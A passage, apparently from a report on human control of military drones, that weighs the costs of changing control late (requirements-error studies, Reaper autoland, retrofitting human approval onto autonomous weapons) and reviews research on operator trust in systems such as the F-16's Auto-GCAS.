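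Changing control late can mean three things. A team may correct a design before delivery, as Thales could have done with Watchkeeper's touchdown rule. It may add autonomy to a vehicle that people already steer, as General Atomics did when it gave the Reaper automatic landing. Or it may add human supervision to a vehicle that already acts alone. There is plenty of evidence on late corrections, but it is disputed. The evidence on added autonomy includes useful case histories, though they have many confounding factors. There is very little evidence on added supervision.

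### Repair costs during development

A small mistake in a requirement can affect a whole design. Suppose trials at the depot showed that operators need 8 seconds to judge a truck instead of 6.5. The drones would have to raise the alert 1.5 seconds earlier, when a truck moving at 15 metres per second is 22.5 metres further away. An engineer can make this change by editing one number before the drones are built, but afterwards the army may need a better camera, new detection software and another round of trials.

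*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates how the cost of fixing a requirements error grows the later a team finds it, for projects resembling a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. It sets the cost at 1 if the team finds the error while still working on the requirements.

| When the team finds the error | Relative cost of fixing it |
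|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The ranges come from three methods, one of which used a hypothetical project. The last range is so wide that its two ends support different policies. At 29 times the cost, a programme might accept a few late corrections in return for earlier fielding, but at 1,500 times, almost any amount of early analysis would pay for itself.

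Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, checked where such figures come from. The NASA paper had listed nine sets of multipliers from earlier literature, and they found that only one was based on real project data. Four came from fictitious examples and one from a pen-and-paper exercise. This criticism applies to the NASA paper's review of earlier work, not directly to its own three estimates. Another familiar set of multipliers, which a popular textbook credits to an IBM institute, can be traced to course notes from 1981.

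Menzies and colleagues also analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. The median time to fix a requirements error was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 minutes in system testing. Times varied so much between errors that these differences were not statistically significant. Only one of the other comparisons showed a significant difference, a threefold rise.

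The data are noisy enough to hide a doubling of the cost, but could hardly hide a hundredfold increase. However, the median project had only six people and lasted two months, and many of the teams were building banking systems or online shops. The records also stop before delivery, so they don't cover the cost of changing a system that crews already use.

Size and subject may not explain everything. The Shape of Code, a blog on software evidence, reports an analysis of one project in which errors took only slightly longer to fix in later phases, and differences between individual developers mattered more. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, by the same author, describes the project as safety-critical software.

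Repair time rose more clearly in a project that combined hardware and software. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, covers four and a half years of work at Bosch on a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Errors that engineers caught soon after the main requirements review took an average of 3.4 hours to fix, including all resulting changes. The average rose to 5.4 hours at design review, 19.9 at system test and 22.7 at vehicle test, nearly seven times the first figure.

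The error that took longest to fix required 86 hours and involved 16 requirements in different documents, which together specified how error signals should interact. Watchkeeper's overrides and altimeters interacted in a similar way, and a reviewer who read one requirement at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem. However, the Bosch averages come from only 76 late errors, and errors missed in several reviews may be harder to fix regardless of when someone finds them.

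The quality of the early design may explain part of the disagreement. Menzies and colleagues mention reports from Toshiba and IBM that errors in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, although the raw data are not available. They also describe a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, on which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. The software engineer Barry Boehm attributed this to a development process that removed risks in the architecture early.

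A programme should probably expect late corrections to a control station or flight computer to cost several times more than early ones, and should not plan around a multiplier of 100. None of these studies isolated changes to human control. Moving an approval step might resemble the Bosch error with 16 requirements, while changing a two-second time limit might take an afternoon if the programmers stored it as a separate value.

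### What an existing vehicle may lack

Adding autonomy to a finished vehicle involves more than writing the software.

| What the new function needs | How a vehicle in service can fall short |
|---|---|
| Sensors | They may not measure the right thing, or may work only at close range |
| Computing power | The onboard computer may have no spare capacity, electrical power or cooling |
| Link capacity | A link sized for one video stream cannot also carry the evidence for the software's proposals |
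| Flight-control access | The autopilot may accept waypoints but no finer commands, or the controls may be mechanical |
| Data rights | The owner may have no legal right to change the code or to let another company do so |
| Testing | Engineers must test the new function and check that it has not upset the old ones |
| Training | Crews have to learn new procedures and unlearn old ones |

On Watchkeeper, better software could have rejected the laser altimeters' readings early in the approach, but it could not have made the altimeters accurate at a height beyond their range.

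Spare computing power and link capacity are fairly easy to include in a new design but awkward to add to a small aircraft with no room left. Data rights depend on the contract. The Defense Science Board advised programme managers to obtain full government ownership of the autonomy software, including the source code and the documents another company would need to upgrade it. For systems already in service, it suggested that buying these rights from the original contractors might be a good long-term investment. In those purchases, the government would be negotiating with the only company able to upgrade the software.

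The studies of repair times also leave out much of what a fleet owner pays. A simple sum shows how large the omission can be:

*C* = *D* + *T* + *nI* + *mR*

Here *D* is the work of redesigning the function, *T* is testing it, *I* is installing it on each of *n* vehicles, and *R* is retraining each of *m* operators. Suppose the depot's army changes the approval display on 100 drone systems that 200 people operate. The redesign takes 10 working days and testing takes 60. Installation takes half a day per system, and retraining takes one day per person.

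10 + 60 + (100 × 0.5) + (200 × 1) = 320 days

The redesign accounts for about 3% of the total. If the army had made the same change before buying the drones or training anyone, it would have avoided the last two terms and probably part of the testing. Measuring only the programmers' time would therefore leave out most of the difference.

Limited space can also make later changes difficult on a large vessel. In *You can't just add autonomy* (2026), Gladman, a chief engineer for naval architecture at Expleo UK, argues against adding autonomy late to future submarines. He points out that sharing decisions between crew and software affects the control room, the division of tasks and the submarine's links with other forces. Designers have to specify who is in control, when control passes between crew and software, and how the crew can override a decision. If they leave this until the hull and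 control room exist, he expects the submarine to be "technically advanced but operationally brittle".

Gladman's article is an opinion piece and includes no costs or programme histories. A submarine is also close to the worst case for a retrofit, because the crew live on board and the control room is hard to enlarge. His argument is weaker for a drone operated from a building on the ground, where the owner can replace the screens without modifying the aircraft.

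### The Predator's control station

The Predator's operators sat in such a station, and replacing it was still difficult. The military had fielded the aircraft quickly. The Defense Science Board found that the systems rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan had begun as remotely operated demonstrators, whose designers had given little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. Spare parts were often unavailable, and the services had not worked out maintenance, staffing or training. The services added people when the machines proved brittle in new uses.

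Wartime haste was only part of the problem. *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (McCauley and Matsangas, 2004) described American drone development over the years as sporadic and haphazard, and suggested that this might have caused high losses and heavy staffing. At the time, the Army assigned up to 24 people to a system of three small drones, usually with only one in the air.

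By the time the Air Force received its 120th Predator, it had lost 56 of the aircraft, according to Aviation International News (2007). Those 56 had cost $224 million, at $4 million each. Enemy fire destroyed some, but most were lost in accidents.

The defence company Raytheon saw a market for a replacement control station and designed one with two former Predator operators. One of them, who now worked for Raytheon, compared the existing displays to an engineer's diagnostic equipment, with complicated menus and easily confused function keys. When something went wrong, the crew had to look up a line of code in a manual. Raytheon's station showed the whole aircraft with faulty parts in red. Its designers also separated control functions to prevent the kind of mix-up that stopped the engine of the Predator B in Arizona.

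Raytheon claimed that its station would dramatically reduce losses, but had not yet shown that it would prevent any. Preventing even one loss in ten would have saved about $22 million on the first 120 aircraft. Raytheon had no buyer, and expected flight certification to take nine months once it found one. General Atomics, which supplied both the aircraft and the existing station, had not adopted the product. Raytheon's difficulty suggests that a replacement can stall for commercial reasons even when its maker believes it has solved the technical problem.

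Much of a control station does not depend on the aircraft. *Design of a Common UAS Operator Interface* (Alicia, Plumlee and colleagues, 2009) compared the tasks of Predator and Global Hawk operators. All 28 emergency tasks were the same. The tasks differed most in the handover of an aircraft between stations, where the two aircraft shared 29 tasks, out of 43 for Predator and 40 for Global Hawk. The paper proposed a common interface with separate modules for whatever was specific to each aircraft. The comparison covered flying tasks but not the sensor operator's work, so the overlap across a whole mission would be smaller.

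Sharing equipment also requires cooperation between its owners. In 2007 the Pentagon directed the Air Force and the Army to combine the Predator with the Army's related Sky Warrior, using the newer Army version as the baseline. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missed Opportunity or Just OBE?*, government auditors later found limited progress. The Air Force planned to buy five of the Army's airframes and had not decided whether to buy more.

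### Automatic landing, early and late

Global Hawk and the Army's Sky Warrior, later renamed Gray Eagle, had automatic take-off and landing from early on. Predator crews landed by hand through a forward camera, with a control delay of about a quarter of a second. Alicia and colleagues cite figures on the consequences, with landings accounting for 67% of Predator mishaps. Human error accounted for 75% of those landing mishaps, and touching down nosewheel first accounted for 81% of the ones due to human error.

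0.67 × 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.41

About 41% of all Predator mishaps involved the same mistake in the same few seconds of flight. The two experts Alicia and colleagues consulted insisted most strongly on automating take-off and landing.

The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. It completed the first automatic landing of a Reaper Block 5 on 7 August that year and the first automatic take-off two days later, according to ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018). The early automatic system had limits that mattered to crews. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demos Automatic Takeoff and Landing Enhancements* (2020) carried the manufacturer's announcement that it had demonstrated landings in stronger crosswinds, at heavier weights, and at airfields with no control station.

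An Air Force test squadron finished a two-day test of the system on 8 July 2021. Trimble reported in *USAF MQ-9s Ready For Autoland, Takeoff Upgrade* that the Air Force planned to release it to the operational fleet the following year. Bernard records in *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* that an attack squadron used it on a training flight on 3 August 2021, the first squadron in its wing to do so. The flight took place almost exactly three years after the first automatic landing and twelve years after the experts' advice.

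The upgrade shows that a manufacturer can move a major function from the crew to the software long after an aircraft enters service. Unlike the Army's existing system, it also let crews divert to airfields without a team on the ground. But it came too late for the Predator, whose landing accidents were the strongest reason for the change.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the retrofit. The Air Force used trained pilots and already had specialised crews at its airfields, so it had a working alternative to automatic landing, whereas the Army gave the job to enlisted soldiers who were not pilots. Wartime demand for patrols also made it hard to withdraw aircraft for modification. If the Air Force had wanted automatic landing as much as the Army did, it might have adopted it years earlier with the same technology.

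The cost is equally hard to isolate, because General Atomics developed the 2020 improvements under a wider contract to modernise the Reaper. Comparing accident rates would not isolate it either, because the Army's aircraft was newer and flew with different crews on different missions.

Audits of other programmes show that retrofits can easily go wrong for reasons unrelated to autonomy. In a 2026 report on the B-52 bomber, GAO found cost, schedule or performance problems in 10 of 13 upgrades. The cost of replacing the engines had risen by about $3 billion since 2023, and the work had slipped by more than 15 months. The problems came partly from the age of the aircraft, but also from the Air Force's decision to begin production with little or no flight testing during development.

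Global Hawk's costs rose for another reason. *GAO Blames Glint of U-2 Retirement*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a GAO analyst blamed "requirements creep". The Pentagon knew that Global Hawk would eventually replace the U-2 spy plane, and added advanced radars and other sensors with little testing. The programme was then going through its fourth restructuring. Global Hawk had automatic landing, but settling that question of control early did not prevent expensive changes elsewhere.

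### Adding human supervision to an autonomous vehicle

Suppose the depot's army buys a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, and later decides that an operator must approve each shot. Adding a control station with an "approve" button will help little unless the drone already has certain features.

| What the drone needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Observable states: the drone can report what it has selected and what it will do next | The operator has a button but no grounds for pressing it |
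| Interruptible actions: there is a point between choosing a target and firing at which the drone can wait | The operator's answer has no effect |
| A safe fallback: the drone can go on flying safely if the answer is "no" or never comes | Refusing a shot creates a new danger |
| Logs: the drone records what it sensed, proposed and did | Nobody can check whether supervision is catching mistakes |

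Even if all four are present, there may be too little time for a person to decide. An autonomous drone doesn't have to wait for a person, so its designers may have chosen a cheap sensor that detects a truck only 4 seconds before the last safe moment to fire. Sending the picture, deciding and returning the answer takes 6.5 seconds, so every approval would arrive 2.5 seconds late. Adding a person to the decision would therefore require a new sensor that detects trucks 37.5 metres further out.

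The structure of the software may be a harder problem. Some programs identify an object, choose a target and plan an attack in separate steps, and an engineer can insert a pause between two of them. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and firing commands, it may contain no separate record of the chosen target to display. Engineers could still put a switch in the firing circuit to let the operator block a shot, but the operator would have to decide from the raw video whether to use it.

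The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) treats this as the original designer's duty. It recommends that people, or other machines, be able to tell easily whether a system in use is working reliably and within the limits of its competence, and that someone be able to take appropriate action if it is not. For example, a drone would meet only part of this recommendation if its operator could see the target but could not tell that dusk had made the classifier unreliable.

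There are few documented cases of adding human supervision late. Most military drones began under remote control, so the services have usually had to add autonomy rather than restore human control. The Patriot crews who kept their launchers on standby after shooting down the Tornado did something similar, but they added a procedure without changing the machine, and the procedure failed within two weeks.

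Changing the level of autonomy is easier when an aircraft already has a way for a person to intervene, as the experimental X-62A shows. It is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force has used since the 1990s to imitate other aircraft, with a pilot who can take back control. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard to switch the software off, but never had to do so during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Its engineers could revise the autonomy quickly because the aircraft already had a dependable way to return control to a person.

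One successful test aircraft and one failed wartime procedure are not enough to estimate a cost. The case for building in the means to observe and interrupt a system from the start rests mainly on engineering logic. That logic is strong when the problem is a missing signal or too little time, and weaker when it is a display that someone can replace.

### Whether separable software makes early decisions unnecessary

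To avoid many of these problems, the Defense Science Board proposed that the services buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle and develop it first. The government would own the software, publish its interfaces and supply it to whichever company built the vehicle. Any contractor or laboratory could then improve it. The Board also wanted each service to start at least one such project, preferably on a vehicle it already had, so it clearly thought the approach could still help existing vehicles.

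Some work of this kind was already under way in 2012. The Navy's Multi-Robot Operator Control Unit could control several types of vehicle, and outside companies could develop additions for it. The Navy was using it with the unmanned boats of its Littoral Combat Ships. Raytheon promised that customers would be able to change the software for a sensor in its control station without recertifying everything else.

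The US Air Force has since applied the idea to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was using a government-owned architecture to put other companies' mission software on both. RTX's Collins Aerospace supplied the software for the General Atomics aircraft, and Shield AI supplied it for Anduril's.

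This is good evidence that an aircraft's builder need not supply its autonomy for the aircraft's whole life. It is weaker evidence that programmes can postpone decisions on human control. The architecture separates the software that carries out the mission from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, and the designers planned for that division before the first flight. A new mission program can use only the commands and data that the interface provides. If the interface has no message for "target proposed, waiting for approval", a rival company's software cannot add that step by itself.

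Conversions of crewed aircraft are a harder test of the design-first argument, because their original designers never planned for autonomy. Sikorsky flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard in February 2022. In October 2025 it presented the U-Hawk, an older Black Hawk with the cockpit removed to make room for cargo. The Black Hawk dates from the 1970s, so an airframe does not need to be designed as a drone to fly without a crew.

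Besides installing software, Sikorsky had to replace the older Black Hawk's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones that a computer can operate. The conversion kept the rotors, engines and other expensive parts that have little to do with human control, and redesigned the parts that are central to it. Sikorsky says that an operator can direct the U-Hawk from a tablet, but showing that the helicopter can fly does not show how well soldiers can direct it under fire or with a poor link.

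These examples show that programmes can change control after a vehicle exists. They support a narrower version of design-first, in which designers must leave room for new divisions of work without having to foresee them all. The Defense Science Board hoped for cheap software upgrades on the same condition, and warned that programmes scheduled around hardware often overlook it.

Leaving room costs money, so designers need a way to decide when it is worth paying for. Suppose a feature that makes a later change easier costs *k*, and the chance that anyone will want the change is *p*. The change would cost *L* without the feature and *S* with it. Ignoring interest and inflation, the feature pays for itself on average if:

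*k* < *p*(*L* − *S*)

Suppose the depot's designers could spend $2 million on spare computing power and a point at which the software can wait for approval. Adding an approval step later would then cost $4 million instead of $14 million. Because the feature would save $10 million if needed, it is worth buying if the chance of needing it is more than 20%. The chance seems likely to be higher than that for a system that may serve for decades, given how many unplanned uses troops in Iraq and Afghanistan found for their drones.

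The answer changes if spare capacity is expensive or likely to become obsolete. A computer that engineers install today for software they might write in ten years could be useless by then, so leaving a standard slot for a new one would be wiser. An interface also goes out of date if its design depends on the software always dividing its work into the same steps. The formula also includes only financial costs. If the missing feature is the ability to stop a weapon, the army may not discover that it needs this feature until the weapon has killed the wrong people.

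## Flight trials, interviews and surveys: whether operators trust and accept the system

The F-16 fighter had been in service for more than 30 years when the US Air Force gave the aircraft's flight computer the authority to take control from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) flies the aircraft for a few seconds when a crash is imminent, then returns control to the pilot. The F-16 is crewed, but researchers have followed its pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS from flight tests into everyday service, which few have done with drone operators.

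Development began in 1983 or earlier, and the Air Force began fielding the system in September 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides on the website of Australia's society of air safety investigators, says that pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it might save lives. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the NASA engineer Mark Skoog says that pilots resisted it early on but later changed their minds.

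### Collision avoidance as the third priority

Auto-GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, which usually happens because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that warnings were not enough because false alarms reduce pilots' trust, an unconscious pilot cannot respond, and a disoriented one may misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. Management by consent would fail for the same reasons, so Auto-GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, although pilots can switch it off.

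Its designers followed three rules, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because a system that pilots switch off prevents no crashes. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes when switched on, but annoys pilots so much that they leave it on for only 60% of their flying. It would prevent about 59% of crashes overall. A version that would prevent only 90% when switched on, but stays on for 95% of flying, would prevent about 86% overall. The real system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record without annoying pilots.

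To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, the programme had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They also rated their anxiety at that moment, which told the engineers whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Previous projects had used height above the ground to define a nuisance, whereas this one used time. The result was a "nuisance budget":

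*B* = *P* − *L*

Here *P* and *L* are times in seconds before impact. *P* is when a recovery stops seeming too early to a pilot, and *L* is when the aircraft's hardest recovery would just clear the ground. As an invented example, if *P* is 3.5 and *L* is 2, the system has a 1.5-second window in which to act. If errors in its map and position could shift its timing by up to 0.75 seconds either way, a trigger in the middle of the window would always work. With errors of one second, the engineers would have to accept either some nuisance recoveries or some crashes, and the order of the rules favours a late trigger.

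Lyons and colleagues then surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The biggest reason the pilots trusted Auto-GCAS was that it avoided false alarms. Once they no longer feared that it would interfere, they became much more accepting of it. It also helped that they had seen it work and that its recovery was familiar, since it levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, much as a trained pilot would.

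Pilots also liked being able to see a recovery coming. Two arrows on their display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point at which the system will act. Because the arrows also show how much room is left, Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots might use them to fly closer to the ground. Pilots therefore need to rely on Auto-GCAS in an unusual way, leaving it on but flying as if it were not there.

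These pilots were not typical users, since they had tested the system during its development. Some of the researchers also worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory or NASA, which Air University's *Performance Wing team researches human machine trust* lists among the partners that helped to create the system.

### How saves and faults affected squadron pilots

A field study of ordinary F-16 pilots at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea was a better test. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the study, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's interviews. The interviews covered how pilots had formed their opinions of the system, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it changed how they flew.

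Pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, and news of the lives it had saved strengthened that trust. It was credited with its first save, over Syria, within months of entering service. By September 2016 it had been credited with four. In one, a foreign trainee flying with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness and the aircraft recovered by itself. The Air Force later declassified the cockpit video, so pilots who had never experienced a recovery could watch one.

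Faults reduced pilots' trust less than laboratory work on false alarms might suggest. Pilots tended to attribute them to hardware problems rather than to the idea of automatic recovery, and many kept a healthy scepticism about the system. A pilot who blames a bad sensor for an unwanted recovery can go on trusting the system once a mechanic has replaced the part, but a repair gives no such reassurance to a pilot who blames the software's logic.

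The researchers were surprised that pilots did not think an activation harmed their reputation, although it might suggest that they had made a dangerous mistake. They were also surprised that the arrows on the display could change how pilots flew on operations, the risk that Lyons and colleagues had raised with the test pilots.

The interviews cannot show how much trust each save added, because pilots were also becoming more familiar with the system over the same period, and there was no comparable group who flew with it but had not heard about the saves. Pilots are also more likely to hear about a recovery that saves a life, which becomes a story throughout the Air Force, than about an unnecessary one, which may be known only to a single squadron.

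### How much trust each phase of flight requires

Interviews held months apart miss changes within a single flight. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, tried to trace those changes during tests of a light two-seat aeroplane that the Canadian company Ribbit had equipped to taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over.

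The study covered two test pilots and three engineers, and drew on about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. Nobody had recorded trust at the time. The participants later watched synchronised cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's movements, and rated their earlier trust from 0 to 1. They also estimated the threshold, meaning the least trust they needed to leave the software in control. In this account, a pilot takes over when:

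*T* < *H*

Here *T* is trust and *H* is the threshold. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 throughout a flight. If the threshold is 0.4 in cruise and 0.8 on landing, the pilot will leave the software in control in cruise and take over on landing, without having lost any trust in it.

| Phase | What affected trust | How much trust the crew needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Slow, simple movements felt safe, but gentle acceleration and braking made pilots impatient | Very little |
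| Take-off | A sudden nose-down movement after lift-off lowered trust even when it was safe | More as speed, vibration and workload rose, and more again in wind |
| Cruise | Trust rose slowly as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots | A steady amount, though experience of ordinary autopilots may have raised expectations |
| Landing | The aircraft moved more while following a precise path to the runway | The most |

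Pilots' behaviour reflected some of this. During take-off, a pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the software, but in cruise it moved away. An exception to the growing trust in cruise came on some flights when the team had to rock the aircraft at increasing frequencies to measure its response. Pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they made them by hand, although they knew the software had finer control.

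A company developing such software could use these results to decide where to put its effort. Making the cruise smoother would add little, because the software already flew it better than the pilots did. A gentler change from the take-off roll to the climb might do more, even if the current one is safe.

But the ratings are weak evidence for the theory. The participants inferred their trust partly from how often and when they had disengaged the software, so using those ratings to explain the disengagements is circular. The threshold is also flexible enough to explain almost anything. When a pilot who trusted the software took over out of impatience, Wang and colleagues treated this as a rise in the threshold, but a simpler explanation is that the aircraft was taxiing too slowly. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit. Wang and colleagues plan further studies designed to measure trust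 from the start.

### What crews' interfaces fail to tell them

In 2012 Maia Cook and Harvey Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems ranging from small boats to the Reaper, of whom 22 had operated vehicles, 19 had operated sensors and 11 had commanded missions. Their 2013 paper, *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, reports that the experts classed the vast majority of their existing tasks as fully human. The computer might stabilise a camera or sort readings into alerts, but people did most of the monitoring and nearly all of the interpretation.

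Alerts were a common problem. For example, a Reaper pilot could receive a warning that the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. In one mode, the aircraft temporarily disregards altitude to give priority to speed, so the error corrects itself. But the same warning could appear because the pilot had not pushed the speed lever fully forward, in which case the error would not correct itself. Pilots had to check several other displays to find the cause, although the system already had the information to show them.

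Crews also wrote on the screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings and record starting values for comparison. One expert said, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". The 90% was an expression of frustration, not a measurement, but the remark fits what investigators found in Arizona, where the Predator B crew depended on a checklist to compensate for a lever with two functions.

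Thirteen of the experts, all from a commercial drone maker, also marked which tasks they would give to automation in about 20 years, when one person might supervise several vehicles. They wanted automation to do much more of the work of detecting and assessing problems, but expected people to stay more involved in choosing a course of action, especially as the stakes rose. This division is close to the threshold between analysis and decision that the laboratory researchers proposed, though it is based on the experts' judgement rather than measured performance.

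Another eight experts, who trained Air Force drone crews, discussed what a supervisor should know about an anomaly. They wanted to see its type and severity on the screen immediately, but were willing to look up details such as its exact duration. The depot's designers could divide information the same way, showing the reason for an alert on the main display and letting operators look up the sensor readings.

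Cook and Smallman avoided asking which display designs people liked, because people often prefer displays that do not help them perform better. Their interviews are good evidence of what crews lacked in 2012, but weaker evidence of what would make crews trust a future system, since nobody had used one.

### Submariners and naval aviators

Megan Field (2019), in a conference paper for the defence company BAE Systems, reports interviews and focus groups with 20 members of the British armed forces who had served for 7 to 36 years. They included nine submariners and five sailors from surface ships. A recurring theme, which submariners expressed most clearly, was that automation intruded on their independence by taking over part of a human teammate's work. This objection has little to do with the automation's interface.

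The participants disagreed about how military life affects trust. Some thought service personnel learn to trust equipment because their commanders take responsibility for it. Others thought bad experiences and a strict hierarchy make people less willing to adapt. If the second group is right, a crew who already feel they have little say in their work might still resist a more reliable machine.

Field also noticed greater mistrust of technology that makes the distinction between person and machine less clear, such as a navigation device that speaks directions instead of showing them. This is a reason to test a talking assistant in a submarine's control room before assuming that a human voice will make it more acceptable. The sample was small and mostly naval, and the analysis depended heavily on the researchers' interpretation of what people said, so the study is more useful for suggesting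 explanations than for comparing the services.

In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, said that naval aviators would need to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones, and could learn to do so by flying with them. His view is plausible given the history of Auto-GCAS, but it is one instructor's opinion about aircraft the Navy did not yet have.

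### How human oversight changes survey answers

Ground troops may be the people who depend most on armed drones. Macdonald and Schneider (2019), in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, surveyed several hundred American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops, and asked whether they would prefer crewed or uncrewed aircraft in different situations. Respondents generally preferred crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were in danger.

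A person fired the weapons in both cases, so this was not distrust of a machine that chose its own targets. Many ground controllers felt that a pilot overhead would understand the fight better, or care more about the people in it, than a pilot at a distant control station. Better communication between the drone's crew and the ground controller, or joint training before they deploy, might address that concern, but an approval button would not. Some of the preference may also reflect differences between the aircraft, such as speed and weapons.

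*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) surveyed nearly 1,000 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy on topics including their willingness to deploy alongside robots with different degrees of independence. The trainees were much more reluctant to serve with a fully autonomous lethal robot than with one under human oversight. Most had little or no operational experience, so the survey measured how they expected to feel.

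Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, put similar questions to a more experienced group, officers studying at American war colleges. In *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), he describes an experiment in which he varied how AI would be used and who would oversee it. The officers' trust depended on these details.

The public reacts similarly. Krause found considerable opposition to lethal autonomous systems in Britain and the United States, but opposition fell significantly when the question included context and did not describe the system as making life-or-death decisions or acting without a person. He judged the evidence mixed and likely to remain volatile.

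If a survey question changes both a system's purpose and its oversight, researchers cannot tell which change affected the answer. The table gives invented results from a survey that varies the two separately.

| Share willing to use the system | With human oversight | Without human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed system | 80% | 60% |
| Armed system | 55% | 20% |

Removing oversight lowers support by 20 percentage points for the unarmed system and 35 for the armed one. A survey that compared only an unarmed, supervised system with an armed, unsupervised one would find a drop of 60 points, and researchers might attribute all of it to the lack of oversight.

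Respondents may also imagine more oversight than a system provides. Someone who approves of a weapon "under human supervision" may picture an operator who calmly studies the target before deciding. The operator at the depot would not have time to judge both trucks, yet a survey could describe that system in the same words. It would be better to tell respondents whether the operator must approve each shot or can only stop it, and how many seconds the operator has to do so.

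### Willing use and use under orders

The number of hours a system flies is poor evidence that its operators accept it, because military personnel often have to use equipment they would not have chosen. The crews who wrote on their screens kept flying missions with those screens. A ground controller who prefers a crewed aircraft may have to accept a Reaper because it is the only aircraft nearby. Demand from senior leaders can also grow while their subordinates have doubts.

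The technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989, explains people's use of a technology by how useful and how easy to use they believe it is. Ease of use matters partly because it makes the technology seem more useful. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) adapts the model to Auto-GCAS, using a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness, which was strongly related to use.

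If ease of use works only through usefulness, its effect on use is the product of the two relationships:

*E* = *a* × *b*

Suppose *a*, the link from ease to usefulness, is 0.3 and *b*, the link from usefulness to use, is 0.6, both on a standardised scale. Then *E* is 0.18, less than a third of the effect of usefulness. With these invented figures, the Air Force would gain more by showing pilots that Auto-GCAS saves lives than by simplifying its controls. This makes sense because Auto-GCAS works automatically, but ease of use would probably matter more for a drone operator who spends hours working through menus.

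The survey shows that these beliefs and behaviour are correlated, but not which came first. Pilots who have flown with the system for a year may call it useful because they are used to it. Auto-GCAS is also already installed in the aircraft, so "using" it mainly means leaving it on, which could reflect a considered choice, a squadron's rules or habit.

Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, followed workers at four organisations as they adopted new software. The opinions of people who mattered to the workers directly affected their intention to use the software only where use was mandatory. Much use in an army is mandatory, so a survey there may partly measure what respondents believe their commander wants. Making the survey anonymous reduces the pressure to answer that way but doesn't remove it.

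Commanders could learn more by recording what people do when they have a choice, such as how often pilots switch off an optional function, how often ground controllers ask for another aircraft when one is available, and whether units request more of a system after a trial. They would also have to ask why, because a pilot may switch off collision avoidance out of distrust or because a particular exercise requires it.

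### Whether involving users early produces acceptance

Auto-GCAS is often used to argue for involving users early. Pilots helped define what counted as a nuisance before anyone set the timing of the recovery. ASASI lists extensive interviews and surveys of pilots among the ways the programme built trust, along with visibility, transparent design and repeated revision. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who examined the system's history and its engineers' views, attribute its success to innovative technical solutions and a close match between the cultures of the engineers and test pilots.

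These explanations are hard to separate because the same programme did all of these things. Its system also worked, and pilots might have accepted an equally good one from engineers who had never met them. Busy pilots may also be more likely to give their time to a project that is already promising. The technology improved over the decades of development, so comparing opinions from the 1980s with those after 2014 would not isolate the effect of consultation.

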